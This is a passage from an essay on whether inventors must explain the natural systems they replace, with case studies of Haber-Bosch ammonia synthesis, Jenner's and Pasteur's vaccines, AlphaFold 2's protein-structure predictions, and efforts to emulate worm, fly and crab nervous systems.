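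Solving the problem of the steel vessel took diagnosis as well as trial. The first two production tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch's team suspected nitrogen, but chemical analysis found none in the damaged steel. Bosch, who had trained as a metallurgist, saw under a microscope that the carbon-bearing crystals that give steel its strength had disappeared. Hydrogen had entered the hot wall and removed the carbon. The team then tested every suitable metal as a protective layer, but hydrogen either destroyed the metal or passed through it.

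Bosch accepted the damage and made it harmless by dividing the vessel wall into two parts. A thin lining of soft steel kept the gas in, and a thick steel jacket around it bore the pressure. Hydrogen seeped through the lining but escaped through small holes in the jacket before it could attack the strong steel. The first converter with such a lining dates from March 1911, and the plant at Oppau began operating on 9 September 1913, according to BASF's *Who we are*. To find this solution, Bosch had to know what was destroying the steel, but not how the catalyst worked.

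### Ertl's explanation

For decades chemists did not know whether hydrogen reacts on the iron catalyst with whole nitrogen molecules or with separate atoms. Ertl quotes Paul Emmett, a pioneer of catalysis research, who still considered the question unresolved in 1974, after fifty years of experiments. A working catalyst is hard to study because it consists of tiny grains with many different faces, partly covered with additives. Ertl instead studied flat single crystals of iron in a very high vacuum. Irving Langmuir had proposed this approach long before anyone had the instruments for it.

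Ertl found that when a nitrogen molecule hits the iron, it splits and sticks only about once in a million times. This is the slowest step, so it limits the whole reaction. He also measured how many nitrogen atoms were on the surface as he raised the hydrogen pressure. According to Physics Today's *Nobel chemistry prize honors career in surface science*, the number dropped sharply, so he concluded that hydrogen reacts with the atoms and not with whole molecules. Potassium makes the molecules more likely to split, and aluminium oxide keeps the grains from fusing together, much as the BASF chemists had guessed in 1910. When researchers combined the rates of all the steps, the yields they calculated closely matched those of industrial plants. Ertl published a diagram of the whole sequence in 1983, seventy years after Oppau opened.

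The explanation did not transform the catalyst. In 2007 Ertl reported that almost all plants still used Mittasch's type of catalyst. *The Evolution of the Ammonia Synthesis Catalyst 'AmoMax®-CASALE'*, which presents a product of Clariant and Casale, says that more than a century of work had brought "only incremental" gains until recently. It calls the new catalyst a breakthrough, but also a customised version of an existing one. Researchers are still filling in details. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports that some additives form cement-like phases, and that their distribution affects how active and stable the catalyst is.

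Ammonia plants improved far more in other respects. The earliest used more than 100 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia, and a good modern plant uses about 28. Engineers achieved this by making hydrogen from natural gas instead of coke, using better compressors and recovering more heat. They understood the physics of all these changes well, and the one component nobody could explain was already good enough, so the industry's growth is not an example of progress without theory.

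### What bacteria still do better

One might expect the enzyme to use much less energy than a plant that runs at 500 °C, but it does not. *Mononuclear Molybdenum and Tungsten Phosphine Complexes* gives the enzyme's reaction under ideal conditions as

N₂ + 8H⁺ + 8e⁻ + 16 ATP → 2NH₃ + H₂ + 16 ADP + 16 phosphate

Cells use the molecule ATP to deliver energy. When ATP splits into ADP and phosphate in a living cell, it releases roughly 50 kilojoules per mole, so sixteen moles supply about 800 kilojoules. The reaction yields two moles of ammonia, which weigh 34 grams, so it uses about 24 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia.

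This is slightly less than the plant's 28, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the plant's includes the natural gas that supplies its hydrogen. The enzyme's eight electrons and eight protons are equivalent to four molecules of hydrogen. Burning four moles of hydrogen releases about 970 kilojoules, which adds 28 gigajoules per tonne and brings the enzyme's total to about 52, nearly twice the plant's. This estimate varies with conditions in the cell and leaves out the energy the cell loses in making ATP from sugar.

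The enzyme's main advantage is that it works at ordinary temperature and pressure. *Investigating the Molybdenum Nitrogenase Mechanistic Cycle Using Spectroelectrochemistry* reports that the industrial process runs at about 500 °C and more than 200 times atmospheric pressure, and estimates that it consumes 1–2 per cent of the world's annual energy production. Chemists have made molybdenum compounds that produce ammonia at room temperature in the laboratory, but these need expensive reagents, and no industrial process works under such mild conditions. Bacteria also make ammonia beside the root that will use it, whereas factory ammonia has to be transported to the field.

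Nobody has yet produced a wheat or rice plant that makes its own nitrogenase and can do without fertiliser. This would be copying rather than substituting, as defined earlier, so engineers need to know much more about the natural system. They have to transfer the genes for the enzyme and for the proteins that build its metal cluster, and protect the enzyme from oxygen, which destroys it. They have made some progress with the parts. *Gain‐of‐Function Engineering of the NifEN Scaffold Into a Self‐Assembling Nitrogenase* describes turning a related bacterial protein into a working nitrogenase. Even here, engineers may succeed without understanding all 27 steps, since a transplanted enzyme would carry out the same steps in wheat as in a bacterium.

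### Jenner and the eighty years after him

Before vaccination, doctors inoculated healthy people with matter from smallpox sores, which usually caused a milder case and left them immune. The historian Victoria Meyer traces the western European practice to a Middle Eastern one called engrafting in *Innovations from the Levant*. Country people believed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, did not catch smallpox. In May 1796 Jenner scratched cowpox matter into the arm of an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps. Some weeks later he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and the boy did not fall ill.

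Jenner did not know that a virus caused smallpox, or how the body becomes immune. Doctors still improved his technique through practice. They found that protection fades and began revaccinating people. They also struggled to maintain a supply because the early vaccines kept dying out, as Works in Progress' *The history of vaccines* recounts. For a long time doctors passed the vaccine from one person's arm to the next, and later they grew it on cows at "vaccine farms". Health workers eventually eradicated smallpox with a later version of Jenner's method.

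Extending the method to other diseases was much harder. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (1997), in *Induced Technical Innovation and Medical History*, observes that nobody conquered another disease this way for almost a century. Jenner had relied on the coincidence that cowpox, a mild animal disease, protects people against smallpox, a deadly human one. Doctors knew of no similar disease that protected against cholera, typhus or measles. To go further, someone had to see cowpox as one example of a harmless relative of a disease-causing agent, and then find a way to make such relatives for other diseases.

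The lack of an explanation also made the existing vaccine harder to defend. Opponents pointed out that nobody knew what caused smallpox or how vaccination worked, and some disputed that the disease was contagious. Mokyr reports that vaccination campaigns had nearly eliminated smallpox from the United States early in the nineteenth century, but it returned in the 1870s. Many states repealed their vaccination requirements, and the disease persisted for decades.

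Louis Pasteur and his colleagues produced the next vaccines, against chicken cholera around 1880, anthrax in 1881 and rabies in 1885. They began with the idea that a specific microbe causes each disease. They grew the chicken cholera microbe in broth and found that old cultures no longer killed chickens but protected them against fresh ones. This gave them a general method of obtaining the agent, weakening it and injecting it. They did not know how the body produces immunity, and other researchers discovered antibodies only in 1890.

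### Mokyr's epistemic base

Mokyr (2005) calls the knowledge of nature that supports a technique its epistemic base. Each technique has a minimum base, the least a society must know before anyone can invent it. For some techniques, which he calls singletons, the minimum is only the knowledge that they work. Others need more, and he finds it hard to imagine anyone discovering magnetic resonance imaging by accident. The knowledge can also be false. People drained swamps because they thought bad air caused malaria, and draining helped because it removed the mosquitoes.

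According to Mokyr, people can develop a technique while knowing little about why it works, but they will then find it hard to improve or adapt. Knowing why it works helps them see what to adjust and waste less effort on ideas that cannot work. If that knowledge does not grow, improvements tend to become smaller and may stop. Mokyr's lecture *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2005) makes the same point about whole economies. It argues that progress would have "fizzled out" if the Industrial Revolution had depended only on spreading and practising existing methods. Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this work. The prize organisation's summary, *Joel Mokyr* (2025), credits him with showing that self-sustaining innovation requires scientific explanations of why innovations work.

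That summary is stronger than Mokyr's own account, in which useful knowledge includes far more than explanations. He points out that eighteenth-century investigators measured and tabulated heat, electrical resistance and many other properties before anyone understood them. By that standard, the Wrights' tables of lift belong to the epistemic base of the aeroplane, and Haber's equilibrium figures belong to that of ammonia synthesis. Mokyr's claim that inventors benefit from knowledge relevant to their technique therefore does not support the hidden premise of the argument from missing explanation, that inventors must explain a natural system that does the same job.

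Vaccination fits his claim well, and so does his example of scurvy, which sailors could prevent with lemon juice. Because nobody knew why the juice worked, few people beyond the navy were persuaded to use it, and scurvy persisted in prisons, poorhouses and armies on land. More theory did not always help. After scientists accepted that microbes cause disease, they spent decades looking for a nonexistent scurvy microbe.

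Ammonia synthesis fits Mokyr's claim less well. He mentions Haber in passing as an inventor who met Germany's need for fertiliser and explosives during a naval blockade. The date is wrong, since Haber succeeded five years before the war. Haber did draw on a broad base of knowledge about equilibria, but much less was known about how the catalyst worked. The small gains after 1913 could be the limit that Mokyr predicts, but in that case Ertl's explanation of the mechanism should have led to larger gains, and for decades it did not. Mokyr can reply that widening the base of knowledge also brings diminishing returns, and perhaps Mittasch had already found nearly the best possible iron catalyst. This reply is reasonable, but it makes his claim compatible with either outcome, so the history of this catalyst hardly tests it.

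Mittasch's later work is a clearer test. BASF built a large research programme on his discovery that mixtures outperform pure metals as catalysts, and by 1923 the company was also making methanol at high pressure over a mixed catalyst. A rule of thumb, to try mixtures under pressure, was enough for chemists to extend the method to other reactions sixty years before Ertl explained ammonia synthesis.

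### Whether testing made the difference

BASF's chemists could test a new catalyst mixture by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over it and measuring the ammonia that came out. A slightly better mixture gave slightly more ammonia, so they could improve the catalyst in small steps, as a computer does when it trains a neural network. Some tests took a long time because the chemists also had to find out how long a catalyst lasted, but they could run 24 tests at once and lost little when one failed.

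To test a new vaccine in 1820, a doctor had to give it to healthy people and then either wait for an epidemic or infect them on purpose. Jenner could infect Phipps because inoculation with smallpox was already accepted and carried a fairly low risk of death. No such practice existed for cholera or typhus. In 1758 the Edinburgh physician Francis Home had tried to inoculate children against measles with blood from patients, but other doctors could not establish his method. One of the few successes before Pasteur came in the early 1850s, when the Belgian doctor Louis Willems protected cattle against a lung disease by inoculating them in the tail with fluid from infected lungs. Farmers could accept losing some animals while he found out what worked.

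Pasteur's group also tested on animals, and made the tests faster. A rabid dog's bite does not always cause rabies, and the disease can take months to appear. Pasteur's assistant Émile Roux drilled into rabbits' skulls and placed infected tissue on the brain, which reliably produced the disease in about two weeks. Research on scurvy sped up similarly after Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found in 1907 that guinea pigs can get it. Researchers could then test foods on the animals, and by 1932 chemists had isolated vitamin C.

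But cheap testing cannot be the whole explanation, because chickens were cheap in 1800 too. Doctors of Jenner's time could have tested vaccines against chicken cholera if they had had any. Mittasch could take metals and oxides from a shelf and mix them in many combinations. Vaccine makers had no comparable supply of candidates until they learned to grow and weaken microbes, and the theory that microbes cause disease gave them a reason to try. They needed only a small part of that theory. Nobody in Pasteur's laboratory ever saw the agent of rabies, which was too small for the microscopes of the time, but they could weaken it by drying the spinal cords of infected rabbits and test the result on dogs.

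## Protein structures predicted without an account of how proteins fold

People who wanted to predict the shapes of proteins could learn from experiments that others had already done, whereas BASF's chemists had to run their own tests to find a catalyst. By about 2020, laboratories had determined the structures of some 100,000 different proteins. DeepMind trained a neural network, AlphaFold 2, on these structures, and it predicted new ones about as accurately as experiments could measure them, even though nobody could say in detail how a protein folds into its shape.

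### Which shape, by what path, and why

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty common kinds, which a cell joins in an order set by a gene. Most of these chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. If researchers unfold a protein in the laboratory and then restore normal conditions, it often folds back into the same shape. The sequence of amino acids therefore contains most of the information that determines the shape.

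A protein chain cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. In *How to Fold Graciously*, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal (1969) considered a chain of 150 amino acids with 300 rotatable bonds. Ten positions for each bond would give 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Proteins fold in seconds, and he estimated that a protein could try at most about 10⁸ shapes in that time. The chemist Martin Karplus (1997) calculated that if a chain of 100 amino acids has 10⁷⁰ configurations and takes 10⁻¹¹ seconds to try each, a full search would last 10⁵⁹ seconds, or about 10⁵² years, while the universe is roughly 10¹⁰ years old.

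Levinthal suggested that nearby parts of a protein chain stick together quickly and that these local structures guide the rest of the folding. Chemists now often picture folding as a funnel, in which most changes that lower the chain's energy also bring it closer to its final shape. This picture explains how proteins can fold quickly, but it doesn't predict what shape a given sequence will take.

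"The protein folding problem" refers to three questions: which shape a sequence ends up in, what intermediate shapes it passes through, and why physical forces favour that shape and path. Levinthal had evidence that the path can matter independently of the final shape. Some mutant bacteria made a version of an enzyme that formed only below 37 °C but, once formed, was stable up to 90 °C. The slow step turned out to be the pairing of two finished chains, so the experiment is better evidence about how proteins assemble than about how a single chain folds.

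### Myers and Kurzweil

Protein folding came up in an argument about the brain ten years before AlphaFold 2. In August 2010 the press reported that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his technology forecasts, expected engineers to reverse-engineer the human brain within a decade. Kurzweil reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design and holds about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million once repetition is removed. He estimated that half of those bytes concern the brain, equivalent to about a million lines of code.

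PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked this reasoning in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, a blog post that Gizmodo reprinted. He argued that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and rules about when to make them, not a design for the brain. In his view, the brain develops as cells interact with one another and with their surroundings, so anyone who started from the genome would have to simulate all of that. He wrote, "We haven't even solved the sequence-to-protein-folding problem", and called solving it "an essential first step".

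Folding was the first obstacle Myers listed. His next example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control cell growth. Biologists could not deduce this role from its structure, so they had to alter one protein at a time and measure what happened to others. Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown sequence into a computer and get "a complete description of all of its functions". AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape rather than everything the protein does, so it did not refute this.

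In a note he added to the post, Myers wrote of the brain that there was "no problem in principle with replicating it artificially" and that a simulator need not "slavishly imitate every protein". In the post itself, he had made the more extreme claim that nobody could simulate a whole brain without knowing "precisely and in complete detail" how RHEB works. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the later one is easier to defend.

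Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and had meant understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. He said he had cited the genome to show that the brain's design was simpler than people supposed, not as a method of reverse-engineering, and that much of the brain consists of modules repeated billions of times. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that the size of a starting set of instructions does not limit the complexity of what develops from it. He compared Kurzweil's argument to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that little information is needed to write all the software that runs on it. He also complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much neuroscientists already knew, and so no baseline for his forecast of exponential growth. The neurologist Steven Novella mostly agreed with Myers in *Kurzweil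 vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), pointing out that the visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself. But he thought Kurzweil was right that some technologies accelerate, as genome sequencing had.

Kurzweil's figure might still limit how much a builder has to specify, if the machine can learn from its surroundings as a child does. But it can be very hard to work out what a short specification produces. The sequence of RHEB takes only about 100 bytes to write down, and biologists had spent decades failing to compute shapes from sequences like it. A small genome is therefore poor evidence that the brain will be easy to reverse-engineer. Both men were also arguing about reverse-engineering the brain, not about building a substitute for it. Kurzweil later defended his reverse-engineering forecast against Paul Allen.

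### Physics and evolution as guides to shape

Physicists knew the basic laws governing the forces between a protein's atoms, but this knowledge did not enable researchers to predict the protein's shape. The obvious method was to emulate the natural process by simulating those forces. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the calculations were too long for proteins of even moderate size and that the approximations were not accurate enough.

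In the early 1990s researchers often announced progress in predicting protein structures, but some had "predicted" structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult and others therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years, experimenters provide the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, teams submit predictions, and assessors compare these with the real structures without knowing which team made which prediction. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues report in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that in the first round, attempts to improve predictions with physics seemed only to make the errors worse. The method that worked was to use a related protein of known structure as a template.

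For proteins without a template, researchers used evidence from evolution. Suppose two amino acids far apart in the chain touch in the folded protein, and one carries a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that reverses one charge may damage the protein unless another mutation reverses the other, so over many generations the two positions tend to change together. Researchers can line up the sequences of related proteins from many species, look for positions that vary together, and infer which parts touch. Researchers using early versions of the method confused direct contacts with indirect links. From around 2010 they greatly reduced this error by analysing all pairs of positions at once. *Starting at Go* (2023) places the general shift from physics to such statistics in the same period.

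### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for proteins related to the one whose structure it has to predict. It puts their sequences in a table, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. A second table holds information about every pair of positions, such as how close together they are likely to be. The network passes both tables through 48 blocks, each of which uses the two tables to update each other.

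The designers also built in some geometry. If position A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A cannot be more than 10 from C. Each block therefore updates the pairs in triangles, which makes it easier for the network to find distances that can exist together in three dimensions.

The final part of the network turns the tables into positions in space, treating each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and rotates them over several steps, often breaking the chain. It then feeds the result back to the beginning and repeats the whole process three times. A real protein's amino acids never start in one place and its chain stays joined, so the intermediate structures don't show how the protein folds in nature.

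The network learned from structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by April 2018. The developers trained it mainly to predict atom positions that closely matched the measured ones. They also hid parts of the table of related sequences and trained the network to fill them in, much as language models are trained. They then used a trained version to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the predictions it rated as reliable, and trained a new network on these together with the real structures. The main training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores.

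DeepMind's team used the knowledge that a protein's sequence largely fixes its shape, that comparing related proteins can reveal which parts are in contact, and that the distances between parts must be consistent with one another. But they did not give the network a way to score hydrogen bonds, one of the main forces that hold a protein together, and it still placed them well. A last step adjusts the structure with a conventional physical model, which removes physically impossible details but does not measurably improve accuracy.

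### The blind test of 2020

CASP's main score, GDT-TS, measures how well a predicted structure fits the real one when a computer lays one over the other:

GDT-TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of their true positions, *P*₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. A score of about 20 is little better than random, a score of 50 means the overall arrangement is right, and a score above 80 means most details are right. Lupas and colleagues consider models that score above 95 comparable to those built from experimental data.

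After 2002 progress nearly stopped for over a decade. On hard targets, the best predictions scored about 40 until 2018, when neural networks that estimated distances raised them to just over 60. DeepMind's first AlphaFold led that year. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets and usually scored above 80 on the hardest, where the next-best predictions stayed below 60. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next-best method. (This measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein.)

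AlphaFold 2's results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said that either the team was close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". Lupas's group could check this with a membrane protein whose structure the team could not have copied, because no one had solved it. The group had spent almost ten years unable to turn their X-ray measurements of the protein into a structure. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, they solved it readily.

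### Prediction and design since then

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that the best predictions in the 2024 round got the overall fold right for all the single-protein targets. Average accuracy has stopped rising, and Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that this is probably because experiments are not precise enough to reveal further gains. Anyone can now look up more than 260 million predictions in Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. DeepMind has dissolved its AlphaFold team. From the company's point of view, "they did it", Moult told Randolph (2026) in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*.

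Groups of molecules are harder to predict. The organisers of CASP (2026) describe complexes of antibodies with their targets as "a major failure area" for neural networks, probably because the two partners have not evolved together and their sequences don't show where they touch. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a Chinese team ranked first in the 2026 round on both these complexes and single proteins by running several prediction programs and choosing among their results. Programs have also become better at predicting how small molecules, such as drugs, bind to proteins. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery sister company, announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, on a hard test of such predictions.

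Designing a protein reverses the task, because the designer chooses what the protein should do, such as bind to a particular molecule, and looks for a sequence that will do it. In May 2026 the research institute Biohub (2026) released models based on a network trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Its researchers used them to design new proteins that, in laboratory tests, bound to chosen targets as tightly as a drug would need to. They could check a design by making the protein and measuring how well it bound, without tracking how it folded.

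Calculating how tightly molecules will bind remains difficult. In the 2024 CASP round, the best method for ranking drug-like molecules by binding strength would have put only about seven pairs in ten in the right order, compared with five by guessing. Giving the teams the correct structures did not help, so knowing the shape is evidently not enough to predict binding strength.

### Whether AlphaFold solved the folding problem

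Critics object that AlphaFold has not solved protein folding, because it provides neither a folding pathway nor an explanation. Lupas and colleagues consider the demand for understanding mostly "semantics", at least when the question is which shape a sequence takes. They agree that folding pathways, changes of shape and the search for binding partners were beyond AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold 2's errors suggest that the difference between predicting a protein's structure and explaining how it folds is more than verbal. Yuan and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 is insensitive to mutations and to the removal of part of a chain. One 2024 target was a fragment of a bird virus protein. Most teams predicted that one end would form a long helix, as it probably does in the complete protein, but in the fragment it folded back and joined a flat sheet. A few models got this right, including four of the five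 from one group that generated very many candidates. The related sequences all come from complete, working proteins, so they contain little information about how a shortened protein folds.

Proteins that change shape are also hard to predict. Ten targets in 2024 had more than one shape, and teams accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one of them. Other proteins, or parts of them, are disordered and never settle into one shape. Teams tried to predict the whole range of shapes adopted by a flexible link of just six amino acids, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement.

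DeepMind set out to predict structures and succeeded. Moult says the company chose the problem because success or failure would be clear. In Marr's terms, AlphaFold 2 computes much the same function as nature, from sequence to shape, by a different procedure. For that function, it is a good counterexample to the hidden premise. But the function is narrower than "folding". Jumper and colleagues say the network is trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. That is enough for a chemist who wants the shape of a normal protein, but not for a doctor who wants to know whether a mutation will make a protein misfold, as happens in cystic fibrosis.

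A better theory might help with these cases, but current theory does not do much better. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds into complex shapes. Neural networks and older physics-based methods both predict these shapes badly unless a similar structure is already known. The best team in 2024 combined the two approaches. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason the networks fail is that too few RNA structures are known. The archive added just 116 structures containing only RNA in 2024.

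### The price of the data

AlphaFold 2 didn't need an explanation of folding because experimenters had already determined so many protein structures. Determining a structure takes months to years. Even at six months each, 100,000 structures took about 50,000 years of laboratory work, and Lupas and colleagues put the public cost at many billions of dollars. Experimenters also needed a good theory of how crystals scatter X-rays, so their results depended on a great deal of scientific explanation, though not of folding.

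The other essential data were sequences. One of the databases AlphaFold 2 searched covers more than two billion, and the similarities among them show which changes natural selection allowed. AlphaFold 2 was substantially less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found a similar dependence in general-purpose AI agents that write and run their own programs to predict structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it.

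Yuan and colleagues point out, however, that AlphaFold can predict the structures of a small fraction of natural proteins without any related sequences, so its parameters probably capture some general rules of protein chemistry that nobody wrote down. But any such rules came from the same archive of structures. Researchers who want comparable results for drug binding are now paying to build another archive. The OpenBind project aims within five years to determine 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules attached.

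## A worm's nervous system and a minimal cell, two attempts to rebuild life directly

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds. Some researchers want to recreate the natural system itself, by simulating a worm's nervous system on a computer or building a living cell with a genome they have written. Missing explanations have held back work on the worm far more than work on the cell. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but nobody has yet simulated the animal faithfully. In 2016, biologists made a living bacterium without knowing what nearly a third of its genes did.

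### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, or nerve cells. John White and his colleagues spent 15 years mapping the connections between them. They photographed thin slices of worm under an electron microscope and traced each cell from slice to slice with coloured pens. The resulting map, or connectome, contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and about 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*).

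A modeller also has to know what each connection does. The diagram does not show whether a chemical synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly, and counting synapses is a poor guide to what a connection does. Researchers killed chosen neurons with a laser to find out which ones a worm needs to escape a touch on the tail. The touch-sensing neurons in the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes is essential to the escape, and just four connections lead to it.

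A neuron's response also depends on its ion channels, the proteins that let electric charge in and out. Researchers can measure these with fine electrodes, but only in one or a few cells at a time, and in a worm they have cut open and immobilised. They still lack measurements for large parts of the nervous system.

Neurons also signal outside synapses. They release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this "wireless" network, which the 1986 diagram leaves out. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers switched on single neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. The signals differed from the predictions of models based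 on anatomy, partly because of wireless signalling. Some of this signalling acted within seconds, so a modeller can't treat it as a slow background change.

Finally, the cells and their connections change during a worm's life. A worm learns to approach smells it has encountered alongside food, but a map of a dead worm cannot show how its synapses strengthened or weakened. Worms also differ from one another. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, and White's diagram combined slices from several animals.

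The diagram was still useful. In Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, the neuroscientist Cornelia Bargmann objects to the claim that nobody knows anything about how the worm's brain works. Biologists have found what most types of neuron contribute to the worm's behaviour, often by using the diagram to decide which cells to test. They know much less about what most of the individual connections do, and a modeller needs to know both.

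### Worms on a computer

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces the right outputs for the same internal reasons as the original. If a model matches only the outputs, they call it a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it could not.

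OpenWorm, an open collaboration launched in 2011, set out to model the worm from its ion channels up to its moving body. Its members had measurements for only a few channels, so they borrowed values from other species. Their virtual worm can crawl, but it does not find its way by smell or temperature, and it does not learn. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the neurons to the body but not back, so the virtual worm's movements don't affect its nervous system.

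A project called BAAIWorm added the missing feedback in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others based on their function. They then used a computer to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The virtual worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. This is progress, but many different synapse settings might produce similar activity, so the match does not show that the computer found the worm's actual settings.

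Another group, also in 2024, trained neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks predicted that activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. From how quickly errors fell as the data grew, the researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The same approach worked for protein structures, but there are still far too few worm recordings. Even a successful network of this kind would be a simulation, because its parts need not correspond to a worm's neurons.

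No model of the worm yet includes neuropeptides. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of a worm's neurons at once, and a typical large study covers about 150, all in the head. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as the need for "more and higher quality experimental data", rather than hardware or algorithms. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, proposes collecting such data by observing, controlling and mapping a worm's entire nervous system.

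The worm's modellers lack an account of the parts as well as data about them. Sandberg and Bostrom held that an emulator needs facts about the parts and not a theory of the whole, which could suggest that the modellers lack only data. But modellers cannot measure everything, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation requires. The worm therefore supports the objection that Timothy Lee raised against Hanson.

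### The fruit fly in 2026

An adult fruit fly has roughly 140,000 neurons in its brain, and researchers published a complete connectome of a female's in 2024. That year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model by treating every neuron in the same simple way, as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Each unit has a voltage *V*, which obeys

*τ* × d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *I*

where *I* is the combined input from other neurons, in volts, and *τ* sets how quickly *V* leaks back to its resting value *V*₀. When *V* reaches a threshold, the unit fires, sends a signal to the neurons it connects to, and resets. The team set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. With so little detail, the model correctly predicted how particular neurons respond and what some circuits do in feeding and grooming.

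In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), announced "91% behavior accuracy" from just the wiring, the synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple neuron model. The announcement drew millions of views and much criticism. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain model could control a body when the company seemed not to have modelled the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Andregg concedes that his team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. In the same article, Kenneth Hayworth, who advised Eon, says he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation,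 called for agreed definitions and tests of success. Without them, the 91% figure is hard to interpret, because it depends on which behaviours the company counted.

A newer connectome covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord, and has about 166,700 neurons according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Within weeks of its release, programmers had posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these worked and found that in most of them, signals did not run from sensation through the brain to movement. The Beat Saber programmer, for example, had trained the system on one piece of music, and it failed on others because it made little use of what the fly "saw".

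Biologists have gotten more from the maps by using them to plan experiments. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes how researchers noticed that eight neurons in a male fly's nerve cord connect to the cells that trigger its escape. They predicted that these neurons would influence the escape circuit, and found that activating them with light made the circuit easier to trigger.

### Thirty neurons in a crab's stomach

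Byrnes used the stomatogastric ganglion, which drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, as his example of a mechanism that is hard to explain but easy to replace. He took his account from a history of neuroscience and said he had not checked the research behind it. Papers by Eve Marder, who has studied the ganglion for decades, support most of what he wrote, but they also show that researchers understand it better than his description suggests.

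Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, recalls working on three types of neuron in a lobster with Judith Eisen in the early 1980s. They realised "to our horror" that nine different circuits would explain their recordings equally well. To decide between the circuits, they killed selected neurons with light and watched what changed. They found that one neuron, LP, inhibited another, AB, indirectly, through a third type of neuron that was electrically connected to AB. The inhibition had appeared to be direct.

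Knowing the right circuit was not enough to explain how it works. Marder describes a later computer model of five neurons in which three different changes to the synapses altered the rhythm in almost the same way. Someone who saw only the altered rhythm could not tell which change had caused it. She therefore considers a connectome necessary but only a starting point. The model's result is also a reason to doubt that BAAIWorm's fitted synapses match a real worm's.

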